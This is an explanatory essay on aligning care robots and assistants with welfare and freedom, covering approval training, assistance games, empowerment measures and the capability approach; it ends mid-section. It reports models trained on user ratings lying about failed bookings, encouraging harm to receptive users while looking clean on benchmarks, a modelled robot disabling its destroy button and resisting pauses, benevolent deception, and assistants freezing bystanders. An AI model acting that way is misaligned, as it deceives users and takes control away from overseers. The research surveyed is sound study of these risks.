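The cheapest score for a company to collect is its users' approval, such as a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when developers train a language model directly on that approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. The researchers trained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations, generated new conversations with the updated model, and repeated this until ratings stopped improving. They used four kinds of conversation with about 128,000 starting points.

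In one of these, the user wants to book a trip, but the booking tool fails without the user seeing it. Users gave poor ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to claim the booking had gone through, or to ask whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In therapy-style conversations, it learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence when users wanted to hear this. It also learned to leave out the drawbacks of harmful choices users were considering, and to agree with extreme political views. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, and the researchers found similar results with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

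They then changed the therapy conversations so that only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from hints about their character and gave everyone else sensible advice. Its results on public tests for toxicity and sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them regardless of the truth) did not change after the training, so an owner who read the average results would have seen no reason to worry.

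The attempted remedies only partly worked. Williams and colleagues added safety examples until they made up as much as 75 per cent of the training data. This improved the model's results on the public tests but did little to reduce the harm in the therapy conversations. They also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking conversations, the model then stopped lying but steered people away from booking instead. The robot in the cake example behaves similarly when its designers forbid only one of its two bad options.

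When the researchers let a trained model write out its reasoning, the reasoning almost always cited the user's well-being to justify the harmful advice. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. Still, the result suggests that a robot's stated concern for people's welfare is poor evidence that the robot serves them.

The experiment's main weakness is that no real people took part. The researchers designed the simulated users so that bad conduct would earn good ratings, and they acknowledge that some of this was unrealistic. The results show what training can do when users reward bad conduct, but not how often real users do so.

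Something similar but milder happened with real users in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

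The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the users' response. It began to withdraw the update three days after the full release. This is the company's own early diagnosis. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, the case doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

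Data from Anthropic's chatbot Claude also suggest that people can approve of conversations that are bad for them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to disempower them. These conversations were a small share of the total, and some people may want to hand over decisions. Making a model pleasant can also do harm, even if it isn't rewarded for approval. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that training for warmth raised the rate of wrong answers by about 7.6 percentage points, and by about 11 points when users stated a belief.

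### How much of this comes from approval

Newer studies cast doubt on the common view that training on people's preferences is the main cause of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models at each stage of their training, using three measures of sycophancy. Before preference training, the models already showed at least 92 per cent of the sycophancy they showed afterwards. Preference training increased it in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. People's preferences may still have had an earlier influence, because many of the example answers used in training came from larger models that had already been through preference training.

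*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain why studies disagree. It found that models defer to a claim in the question before any training as assistants, and defer more when the claim comes from a professor. At that stage the models rarely dropped a correct answer because the user objected, but every later version did. So the stage at which sycophancy seems to begin depends partly on which of these behaviours a researcher measures.

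*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) examined human choices in three datasets and found that people preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points. Often this was appropriate because the user was right. The researchers also tested 14 finished models and found that adding a profile of the user just before the question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. This matters for household robots because they would probably remember a lot about their owners.

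These results mean a robot could be sycophantic even if nobody trained it on approval. They are weaker evidence against the findings of Williams and colleagues, because the newer studies examine ordinary preference training and its data, while Williams and colleagues repeatedly optimised for users' ratings. A company that let its robots keep learning from their owners' ratings would be closer to the Williams experiment.

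*Position* (2026) argues for training language models to serve people's long-term well-being instead of their short-term approval. That would remove some bad incentives, because the score would count a traveller's unhappiness at reaching the airport without a ticket. But any measure of long-term well-being would also omit something, and a robot that plans further ahead has more time to change what a person wants.

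### Letting the robot learn the goal

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a different approach in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Designers would not fix the goal in advance, and the robot would learn it from the person. Researchers now usually call this an assistance game. The human and the robot both receive the same reward,

*R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ)

where *s* is the state of the world, *a*ᴴ and *a*ᴿ are their actions, and θ stands for what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The robot begins with a probability for each possible θ and revises these as it watches the human act. Since they share the reward, the human benefits from teaching and the robot from learning.

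Suppose the robot estimates a 60 per cent chance that Ada wants it to make her tea. Making the tea scores 4 if she wants that and −10 if she wants to make it herself. Asking her subtracts 1 from the score because it interrupts her, and doing nothing scores 0.

Make tea: 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 10 = −1.6

Ask first: 0.6 × 4 − 1 = 1.4

The robot asks even though it has no rule about asking. With these numbers, it would go ahead without asking only if it were more than 90 per cent sure.

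That protection disappears if the robot becomes confidently wrong. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that what a robot learns from an action depends on the human's whole policy, including what she would have done if she had wanted something else. If Ada says "I'm fine" out of politeness and the robot takes her literally, every polite refusal makes it more certain of the wrong answer. The 2016 model also treats θ as fixed. If the robot talks Ada out of cooking, it cannot represent the change in her wishes, and may take her new behaviour as evidence of what she wanted all along.

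A robot that serves several people needs a way to combine their wishes. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that maximises the sum of everyone's payoffs, which brings back the problem of the noisy resident. People may also have a reason to mislead the robot about what they want, for example by exaggerating. In the version analysed, people first show their preferences by choosing for themselves, so a misleading choice lowers their own payoff. The paper examines how far this reduces the incentive to mislead.

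Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest having a human regularly revise the proxy, which stays fixed between revisions. If the robot could do anything between revisions, the only safe choice would be to switch it off at once. If it reduces an omitted attribute only when this raises the proxy score, the human can do better by always scoring the attributes where a small increase would add most to welfare. For Ada, an extra hour of safety or company is worth more than an extra hour of self-direction until each has four hours, and then somebody should stop the robot. This seems workable if Ada can tell the robot when it is doing too much, but it is much harder if she has dementia or if the robot influences what she says.

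### Optimising less and keeping scores separate

Designers could also have the robot optimise less strongly. Ada would have been as well off as possible if the robot had stopped when its score reached 4.00, but knowing that would have required a way to measure self-direction. A modest target also doesn't restrict how the robot reaches it. A robot that must prevent cake-eating on four evenings in ten can use reminders, or it can hold the cupboard shut on four evenings.

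The quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, does limit the means. The robot might rank the things human carers do by expected score and choose at random from the best tenth. No action can then be more than ten times as likely as it is among human carers. If carers lie about mouldy cake on one evening in 200, the robot will do so on at most one in 20. Smiley faces and euphoride would almost disappear, but ordinary white lies could become more common, so a quantilizer would still need a ban on deception.

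Keeping several scores separate makes the trade-offs between them visible. A single total can easily hide them, as OpenAI's update shows. By OpenAI's account, nobody decided to give up honesty for approval, but adding one more signal changed the balance. A robot with separate scores could follow a rule that none may fall below its current level without the person's agreement. The robot then couldn't reduce someone's safety to give them more companionship, or the reverse, unless they agreed. But the rule wouldn't protect self-direction, which has no score. With a separate score for each resident, the same rule would stop the robot from moving the noisy resident without her agreement. But it might also stop the robot from doing much at all, since most changes make something slightly worse for someone.

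### Well-being as a First Law

Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024), in *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, give a mathematical sketch of Asimov's First Law in which other people's well-being is the robot's goal. They use active inference, a theory on which living things act to make the world fit their internal model of it. The model includes preferences, because it describes how things should go from that person's point of view. Well-being at time *t* is then

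well-being(*t*) = log *P*(*d*)

where *d* is the data the person has at that time and *P*(*d*) is the probability her model gives it. Harm is the same quantity with the opposite sign. If Ada's model gives an evening a probability of 0.5, it scores −0.69, while an evening with a probability of 0.01 scores −4.61.

The robot has to learn Ada's model by observing her. It then chooses actions that are likely to keep harm to her low and that reduce its uncertainty about that harm, which gives it a reason to ask questions. Da Costa and colleagues expect it also to learn to obey people and protect itself, because disobeying people harms them and a broken robot can't help anyone.

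For several people, they suggest one option is to set the same preferred range of harm for each person and multiply the probabilities together. How well this protects individuals depends on the shape of the range. They mention an exponential curve, and multiplying exponential curves gives exp(−λ(*h*₁ + *h*₂ + …)), where *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the harms to different people and λ sets how steeply the curve falls. This product depends only on total harm, so the robot could sacrifice the noisy resident again. They also mention a soft threshold for well-being, which would protect her better if the robot applied it to each person.

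Adaptation is also a problem for this definition of well-being. Once Ada is used to the planner, her model will probably fit her days again, and her measured well-being will recover.

Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge that a robot following their First Law would do what makes people better off even when those people order otherwise, so they suggest limiting its power to intervene until it understands people well enough. They also accept that a benevolent robot might deceive people for their own good, as with white lies. Such a robot would tell the man with diabetes that his cake had gone mouldy whenever it calculated that the lie would leave him better off. The proposal is still conceptual, because robots that can model people in this way do not yet exist.

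## Freedom measured as what a person can bring about

A robot that has people's freedom as an objective needs a numerical measure of freedom, just as it needs one of welfare. The best-developed candidate is empowerment, which the computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It measures, in bits, how much a person's actions can determine what happens next. It does not depend on what she wants or how she feels, so a robot cannot raise it by talking her out of her wishes or putting her in a good mood.

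The definition comes from communication theory. Engineers describe a telephone line by its channel capacity, the largest amount of information that can get from one end to the other. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv treat a person's actions as what goes into the line and the later state of the world as what comes out:

empowerment = max *I*(*A*; *S*), where *I*(*A*; *S*) = *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *A*)

*A* stands for her next *n* actions and *S* for the state of the world after them. *H*(*S*) is an observer's uncertainty about that state before learning what she did, and *H*(*S* | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains after. The difference, called mutual information, measures how much of the result her actions explain. "Max" means she picks her actions in whatever way makes the difference largest. Empowerment therefore measures what she could bring about, even if she never does it.

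Suppose Ada stands in a hall with four doors, which lead to the kitchen, the bathroom, the bedroom and the garden. If she uses each equally often, an observer's uncertainty about where she will end up is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Knowing which door she took removes that uncertainty, so her empowerment is 2 bits, equivalent to two yes-or-no choices.

A person in a corridor can try to step forward, back, left or right. The walls block her on the left and right, so her four actions have three possible results, and her empowerment is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. If a robot parks in front of her, she can only step back or stay where she is, which gives 1 bit. If someone then shuts the door behind her, all four actions leave her in the same place and she has 0 bits. Over longer periods, the measure still counts different results, regardless of how many routes lead to each one. On an open floor marked out in squares,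 three steps allow 64 sequences of moves, but these end on only 16 squares, so her empowerment is 4 bits.

Results that happen regardless of what Ada does add nothing to her empowerment. If the planner robot takes her to all four rooms on a fixed timetable, she sees every room, but her empowerment over where she spends the day is zero.

### Three quantities in place of three laws

In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) proposed replacing Asimov's laws with empowerment. Quanta Magazine (2017) describes this as a bottom-up approach, in contrast to attempts to define from the top down how a robot should behave. The robot would track three quantities, one for each law.

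Instead of following Asimov's First Law, the robot tries to maintain the human's empowerment. An injury reduces what a person can do, and death reduces it to zero, so the robot has a reason to protect her. It also has a reason to act when a falling shelf is about to pin her down, which covers the First Law's clause about inaction. But locking her in the house for her safety would also lower her empowerment, just as the humanoids in Williamson's story lowered Underhill's when they stopped him from driving.

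The Second Law becomes a measure of how much the human's actions can determine the robot's later state. A robot that ignores Ada scores zero, while one that responds differently to each of her words and gestures scores highly. For the Third Law, the robot maintains its own empowerment. A broken arm or a flat battery would leave it able to change very little, so it has a reason to avoid both.

The scheme is attractive because nobody has to define "harm" or "order" in words. Salge and Polani point out that the robot needs no explicit understanding of human language and conventions, and that the same formulas apply to robots with very different bodies. They support the proposal with simple proof-of-principle scenarios, so it remains untested on people.

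The replacement for the Second Law is weaker than obedience. Channel capacity depends only on whether different commands have different effects, so a robot that turned left whenever Ada said "right" would score as highly as one that obeyed her. The replacement for the Third Law carries a different risk. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) warn in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* that an assistant trained to empower itself would become a general power-seeker. A designer who uses all three quantities must decide how much the robot's own empowerment counts when it conflicts with a person's.

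Sledge's operation shows another gap in empowerment as a measure of freedom. He lost the ability to form a plan and carry it out, yet his empowerment would hardly have changed. His arms and legs could still move things as well as before, and empowerment assumes that he might use them in any way at all.

### Counting the goals a person can attain

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure that deals with this by counting goals. Their robot considers every goal Ada might have, instead of trying to work out what she wants as it would in an assistance game. A goal is a set of states of the world, such as all those in which she is in the garden. For each goal, the robot uses a model of how she would behave if she had it, including her habits and mistakes.

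The calculation starts with her capability *C* to attain each goal. If she has attained it, *C* = 1. Otherwise

*C*(now) = γ × the average *C* at the next step

where γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes delays count against her. *C* is therefore the probability that she attains the goal, reduced for the time it takes. If Ada would reach the garden in two steps with a probability of 80 per cent, and γ is 0.9, then *C* = 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.65.

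Her individual power *I* combines all the goals:

*I* = log₂(*C*₁^ζ + *C*₂^ζ + *C*₃^ζ + …)

The exponent ζ must be greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham recommend 2. The table applies the formula with ζ = 2 to some invented situations, ignoring delays.

| What Ada can attain | Sum of the squares | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Any of four goals, with certainty | 4 | 2 bits |
| Either of two goals, with certainty | 2 | 1 bit |
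| One outcome, whatever she does | 1 | 0 bits |
| Any of four goals, with a 50% chance of success | 4 × 0.25 = 1 | 0 bits |
| One of four goals at random, whatever she does | 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25 | −2 bits |

Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from a list of requirements. Adding a goal that the person cannot reach must not change the score. Power over independent parts of life must add up, so the formula uses a logarithm. For example, a choice of four breakfasts and a choice of four television programmes are worth 2 bits each, and together they give 16 combinations, or 4 bits. Reliable options must count for more than unreliable ones, so the formula uses an exponent above 1. They set the exponent to 2 because complete helplessness in the face of chance then scores as far below zero as complete control scores above it.

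The fourth row is the most debatable. Many people would rather have a 50% chance at any of four goals than one fixed outcome, yet the formula gives both the same value. If the exponent ζ were 1.5, the 50% chances would be worth half a bit. Choosing the exponent means judging how much people should value reliability, and this choice affects what the robot does for them.

A long list of trivial goals can also outweigh a short list of important ones. If Ada can watch any of 64 television channels or visit any of four friends, she has log₂ 68 = 6.09 bits, and a robot that stopped the visits would lower that by only 0.09 bits. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the choice of goals can distort the result this way. They mention giving each goal a weight that the robot learns and updates, which would bring the design closer to an assistance game.

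### Dividing power among several people

A robot that serves more than one person needs a rule for adding up their power. Heitzig and Potham use

*P* = −log₂(2^(−ξ*I*₁) + 2^(−ξ*I*₂) + …)

where *I*₁ and *I*₂ are the power of each person, and a larger ξ gives more protection to those with the least. Take two people and set ξ to 1. If each has 2 bits, the sum in brackets is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, so *P* = 1. If one has 3 bits and the other has 1, the sum is 1/8 + 1/2 = 5/8, so *P* = 0.68. The robot prefers the equal division although the total is 4 bits in both cases. The person who drops from 2 bits to 1 adds 1/4 to the sum, while the one who rises from 2 to 3 takes away only 1/8. Even if the more powerful person's share grew without limit, *P* would only approach its original value of 1.

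This protection weakens as the number of people who benefit increases. Heitzig and Potham prove that no gain to *k* others who start with one bit each can make up for one person's loss of her last bit, if *k* is at most 2^ξ − 1. With ξ = 1, that protects her against one other person but not against two. ξ would have to be about 4.4 to protect the noisy care-home resident's last choice from her twenty neighbours if they also had one bit each, and higher in a larger home.

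The robot then combines the values of *P* for all future moments into one long-term figure, *L*. Two more parameters make periods of low power count more heavily than periods of high power, and make the robot prefer predictable futures to gambles. It chooses among its actions at random, with probabilities proportional to

2^(β × *Q*)

where *Q* is the long-term power it expects after the action. With β = 5, an action that is better by one bit is 32 times as likely. Heitzig and Potham avoid full maximisation because *L* will almost certainly miss some important aspects of power, and they cite the theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell on incomplete scores.

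This kind of moderation is a problem for the two-part design because it cannot enforce either constraint by itself. Every available action keeps some probability above zero, including holding a door shut or telling a lie. Heitzig and Potham also mention using their measure as a limit. The robot would assist its user in some other way, but would take only actions that it expects to keep long-term human power from falling. They note that such a limit might sometimes leave the robot with no permitted action.

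### Menus, confirmations, commitments and off switches

Heitzig and Potham work out what such a robot would do in several small models. A robot that maximised Klyubin's measure would offer people as many options as possible, but theirs limits the menu because people make mistakes. Suppose Ada wants one of *k* dishes and picks it with probability

e^β / (e^β + *k* − 1)

where β now measures how accurately she chooses. The best number of dishes is then about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1). With β = 2 and ζ = 2, the robot offers six.

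Six dishes is a long menu for someone who chooses this badly. She gets the dish she wants only 60 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent if the menu had three. If she would rather have a shorter menu and a better chance of getting what she wants, a higher ζ suits her better. With ζ = 3, the robot would offer about three dishes.

The possibility of mistakes also gives the robot a reason to ask for confirmation. Suppose Ada gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time and γ is 0.99. If the robot acts on her first order, her capability to get what she wants is 0.89. Asking for confirmation once raises it to 0.96, because the robot starts again whenever her answers disagree. Asking a second time would lower it very slightly because of the delay, so the robot asks once and then obeys. In an earlier version of the work, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term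 Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) calculated that the robot would ask twice, because they left out the delay in the final, successful round.

The robot also makes binding commitments about how it will respond to people. The 2025 paper gives the example of a robot that can do either of two tasks and has two buttons for a human to press. If the buttons have no labels, she can only guess, so each task has a 50 per cent chance and her power is log₂(0.25 + 0.25) = −1 bit. If the robot does one of the tasks without asking, she has 0 bits. If it commits itself to a task for each button and tells her which is which, she has close to 1 bit, as long as she rarely presses the wrong one. This repairs the fault in the replacement for the Second Law, because a robot that secretly swapped left and right would leave her guessing. But a robot could also commit itself to responding unpleasantly to one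 of her choices, which would look a lot like a threat.

In this model, the robot can enable or disable its own pause and destroy buttons. More troublingly, Heitzig and Potham find that it will usually disable the destroy button and leave the pause button on. Each working button gives the human an extra choice, but she loses the robot's help while it is paused, and loses it for good if she destroys it. In one simulation, the human had 100 bits with the robot's help and 90 without it. The robot left the pause button on only if the chance that she would press it at any given step was below about one in eleven.

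As a rough rule, the robot allows a pause while the chance of one, multiplied by the number of bits the person would lose, is less than one. The robot is therefore less willing to be paused the more useful it thinks it is and the more often people want to pause it. This is worrying in light of Sledge's failed attempt to destroy the humanoids' central machine. People who keep pausing a robot may have noticed something that its world model leaves out, so it would be safer to put the pause button beyond the robot's control.

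Heitzig and Potham also expect, but do not prove, that the robot would tend to share resources equally and follow helpful social norms, such as driving on the same side of the road as everyone else. They also expect that it would give people the means to harm themselves only if it expected them not to do so. They think it might acquire more power than the people it serves, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand. Designers could discourage people from becoming dependent on the robot by having it plan as if it had a small chance of breaking down at every step.

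### When a false belief gives people more power

Heitzig and Potham also acknowledge that their robot might lead people to hold false beliefs about one another. This could happen if knowing the truth would make people cooperate less and so achieve fewer of their goals.

In a hypothetical example, Elsa shares a kitchen with another resident, and each cleans only while she believes the other does most of the cleaning. At least one of them must be wrong. When the kitchen is clean, each woman can cook any of four meals, which gives her 2 bits. When it is dirty, each can cook only two, which gives her 1 bit. With ξ = 1, their combined power *P* is 1 when the kitchen is clean and 0 when it is dirty. A robot that tells each woman that the other does most of the cleaning therefore raises their combined power by one bit.

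Heitzig and Potham's measure counts many ordinary lies as a loss of power. Suppose the man with diabetes has four ways to spend his evening, one of which is eating cake. If the robot holds the cupboard shut, he has three, and his power falls from 2 bits to 1.58 by either measure. If the robot instead tells him that the cake is mouldy, Klyubin's measure stays at 2 bits, since he could still open the cupboard and eat. Heitzig and Potham's falls to about 1.58, because a man who believes the lie will not eat the cake even if he wants some. But their robot also looks ahead, so if it predicted that the cake would eventually blind him and put many other goals out of his reach, their formula could give the lie a higher score.

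Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for any gap between what people believe others will do and what the robot predicts. This might stop the lie in the kitchen, but it would not apply to the cake, because it covers only beliefs about other people's behaviour. A large enough gain in power could also outweigh the penalty, and they say it is unclear whether such manipulation is undesirable when it increases people's power overall. A robot with freedom as its objective will therefore avoid some deception, but the objective does not forbid it, so in the two-part design the ban on deception has to be a separate constraint.

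### Helping one person at another's expense

Heitzig and Potham report only one experiment, in their 2025 paper, and it took place in a small grid of squares. A human stood behind a locked door that she could not open. The robot did not know which square she wanted to reach, so it treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of her way. The last step is the most encouraging, because nobody had told the robot that blocking a doorway was bad. But the grid held only one human and offered no opportunity to gain power by lying to her, so the experiment tested none of the difficult cases. The 2026 paper is purely theoretical and calls for tests in large environments with real people.

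Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, added a second person. Their five-by-five grid contains a user, a bystander and an assistant that serves only the user. The two people each try to reach their own goal square, and boxes can block their way. When either person arrives, a new goal appears elsewhere. The researchers estimated empowerment three steps ahead, using the mutual information for a fixed pattern of behaviour instead of the maximum over all patterns. They counted the bystander as disempowered if she had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

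They compared an assistant that maximises the user's empowerment with one that infers the user's current goal and helps her reach it. They also varied what the assistant could do, using 100 random layouts for each set of abilities. The table gives the percentage of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
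|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The difference between the objectives is statistically significant only in the last two rows, where the assistant has the most power. When the goal-inferring assistant could freeze the bystander, it did so repeatedly whenever she tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated her movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal. The assistant that maximised empowerment had less reason to freeze her, because its calculation already assumed that other people move at random.

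In other layouts, the assistant harmed the bystander less directly. One assistant pushed boxes towards her goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the run. Another left her trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there. A ban on coercion would rule out the freezing, but it probably wouldn't require an assistant to free someone it hadn't trapped.

Under the paper's definition, a drop of any size counts as disempowerment, so a rate near 50 per cent might mean only that the assistant helped bystanders about as often as it hurt them. That explanation is much less plausible for the 96 per cent figure. The layouts were also artificial, with small spaces and boxes that made obstruction easy. The experiment shows that a robot can disempower bystanders without aiming to, but it gives little idea of how often this would happen in a real home.

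Yang and colleagues then added the bystander's empowerment to the assistant's objective, with equal weight. They used 110 layouts in which people had to collect a key before they could enter their goal squares. In 106 layouts, an assistant that served only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of the 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. However, the user reached significantly fewer of her goals. A simple sum also treats 3 bits for one person and 1 for the other as equal to 2 bits each. Heitzig and Potham's formula would favour whoever had less power, though nobody has yet tested it on these layouts.

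### An assistant that leaves the decisions to people

Ellis and colleagues also used empowerment to build a working assistant for real people, though it writes code and has no body. They wanted a language model that completes the routine parts of a program and stops when the programmer has a decision to make. Exact empowerment is too hard to compute for text, so they used predictability as a stand-in. If a language model can predict what the programmer will type next, we learn little about how the program will turn out from seeing her type it, and she loses almost no influence by letting the assistant type it for her.

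The mathematics supports this in one direction. The information that her next word carries about the finished program can't exceed the uncertainty about that word:

*I*(next word; later text) ≤ *H*(next word)

Predictable text is therefore always low in empowerment, but unpredictable text, such as a typing error, can be low in it too.

The researchers cut existing programs off at random points and trained the assistant to supply the next stretch. A language model estimated the probability of each possible continuation, and the stretch ended before that probability fell below a threshold. If the threshold is 0.8 and the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.97 and 0.30, the first three together have a probability of 0.83, but adding the fourth lowers it to 0.25. The assistant therefore learns to supply three pieces and leave the fourth to the programmer. The method needs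 no ratings from users, so it removes the incentive to please them that corrupted the models in Williams and colleagues' experiment.

In simulations, a larger language model played the programmer. The new assistants raised its success rate on difficult problems by an average of 192 per cent, compared with assistants trained on the same programs without the stopping rule. Ellis and colleagues then recruited 18 people to work on programming problems, first alone and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. One was a new assistant, and the other was the same model without the training, limited to short suggestions. Neither the participants nor the researcher knew which was which.

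Fourteen of the 18 participants (78 per cent) said they would enjoy using the new assistant more (p = 0.015). Participants accepted 8.1 per cent of its suggestions, against 6.2 per cent for the other assistant, and later deleted less of the text they had accepted. The new assistant also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person against 333, and they were roughly half as long. Some people may have preferred it because it interrupted them less, and the study can't separate that from any gain in empowerment. Participants did not find its suggestions significantly more relevant, and all the tasks were competition problems, which differ from most real programming.

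Ellis and colleagues hope to extend the approach to assistants that notice when a person is about to do something predictable and do it for her. Most programmers probably want that for routine code. In a home, it could turn the robot from a helper back into a planner. If Ada gets up at seven every morning and makes tea, her behaviour is almost perfectly predictable, so making the tea gives her almost no power on this measure. A robot that made it before she reached the kitchen would appear to take nothing from her, even if making her own tea was the part of the morning she valued most.

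## Capabilities: joining welfare and freedom, and the limits of acting for someone's good

The capability approach concerns the opportunities that people have reason to value. It can therefore show that making her own tea matters more to Ada than choosing a television channel, which a count of bits cannot. The economist Amartya Sen set it out in the 1980s, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum later added a list of things that everyone should be able to do and be. The approach joins the robot's two objectives, welfare and freedom, because a capability is a freedom and having enough capabilities is part of living well.

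Sen uses "functionings" to mean the things a person does or is, such as eating well or having friends round. A capability is a real opportunity to achieve a functioning. In one of his examples, a fasting person and a starving person have the same functioning as far as food goes, but only the fasting person could eat. Similarly, a diary of Ada's day would not show whether she gave up cooking by choice or because the planner robot always did it first.

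Nussbaum's list has ten central capabilities: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; living with other species; play; and control over one's environment. Practical reason means forming one's own idea of a good life and planning for it. Affiliation covers both having company and being treated as an equal. Nussbaum holds that everyone is entitled to a threshold level of all ten. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) explains that, in her view, a life without these freedoms would lack human dignity.

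These thresholds do not fall when a person adapts to having less. Nussbaum also refuses to shorten her list of capabilities for disabled people. People once assumed that someone blind or deaf could not go to university, and a shorter list would have been an excuse not to test that assumption.

### Care robots, one capability at a time

Several philosophers have applied the capabilities approach to care robots since about 2010. *Robots and Human Dignity* goes through Nussbaum's list of capabilities to consider robots that older people might use. It uses capabilities partly because the word "dignity" resolves few disputes by itself. For example, campaigners both for and against assisted dying use the word.

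An exoskeleton that helps a frail man walk improves his bodily integrity, which for Nussbaum includes moving about freely. It may also improve other capabilities by getting him to a concert or a friend's house. A robot that lifts him out of bed like an object could humiliate him, which is a loss of affiliation. A monitoring robot can call for help after a fall, but relatives who look in through its camera may visit less often. Privacy is not on Nussbaum's list, so the paper derives it from being treated as an equal. The paper also objects to a robot that stops someone with dementia from leaving a building, because this limits her freedom.

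Carers need capabilities too. *Carebots and Caregivers* argues that caring for someone can have moral value for the carer, so a robot that takes over the work may deprive her of something important. Tamir (2025), in *Ethical governance of AI-based humanoid carebots*, cites a study of a Japanese nursing home that tried care robots. The robots did not save labour in the end, and staff had to deal with them during time they had previously spent with residents. A single home can't show how common this is, but it suggests that robots can leave carers and residents with less of each other's company.

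Pareto and Coeckelbergh (2024), in *Social Assistive Robotics*, object that most ethical writing on these robots considers only the robot and its user. For instance, a town might pay for home robots by closing its day centre. Each robot could help its owner, but the owners would lose the place where they met. In *How I learned to love the robot*, Coeckelbergh also wants the capability approach to consider what particular technologies change, instead of treating technology as a mere instrument. A possible example is the feeding robot, which makes it less clear what eating independently means.

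Nussbaum's list shows designers what to look for, but not what to do about a robot that improves one capability and damages another. *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026) combines the list with care ethics, which emphasises relationships and dependence, because a single theory might miss some of the concerns that caregivers raise. Combining theories helps describe people's concerns, but designers need a more structured model to decide whether a robot may do something.

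### The lives open to a person

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, provide such a model. It describes the lives open to someone at the time she deals with an AI system. Her resources, *x*, include money, a home, information and any robot she can get. Her personal characteristics, *c*, include her strength and skills. The social conditions around her, *s*, include roads, libraries and customs. She chooses a way of using what she has, *f*, and the result is

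*b* = *f*(*x*; *s*, *c*)

where *b* is a list of functionings, or roughly one way of living. A two-storey house is safe shelter for someone with strong legs, but not for someone who can no longer manage the stairs. A library lets her read only if she can get there, see the page and understand the language. The same robot can therefore give two people very different freedoms.

London and Heidari define three sets of lives:

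- *Q*, her option set, contains every way of living that she could achieve.
- *Q*∗ contains the lives in *Q* that keep her at or above a basic minimum in every central capability.
- *M* contains her best lives, meaning those in *Q* that no other life in *Q* beats by her own considered values.

One life ranks above another only if it is at least as good for every one of her goals and better for at least one. The model never adds her goals into a single total, partly because some people hold that parts of their lives cannot be traded off against other things. *M* can therefore contain several very different lives, and she chooses among them.

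Suppose Ada cares most about cooking and her friends. The table rates, from 0 to 10, four ways she could live without a robot. For brevity, it covers only two central capabilities, health and control, and sets the minimum for each at 4.

| Way of living | Health | Control | Cooking | Friends | In *Q*∗? | In *M*? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooks for herself, too tired to go out | 5 | 7 | 8 | 2 | yes | yes |
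| Eats ready meals, sees friends most afternoons | 5 | 7 | 0 | 8 | yes | yes |
| Eats ready meals, watches television | 5 | 7 | 0 | 2 | yes | no |
| Cooks dinners for friends, exhausts herself | 3 | 7 | 6 | 6 | no | yes |

Television is acceptable but not among her best lives, because the first two are both better. The dinners are among her best lives even though they take her below the minimum for health. London and Heidari allow for this, since they think society owes people a real chance to live above the minimum but generally shouldn't force them to take it.

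### Two conditions for acting permissibly

London and Heidari give two conditions that any permissible interaction must meet. In both, a prime marks a set as it stands after the interaction.

Condition 1: *Q*∗′ is not empty.

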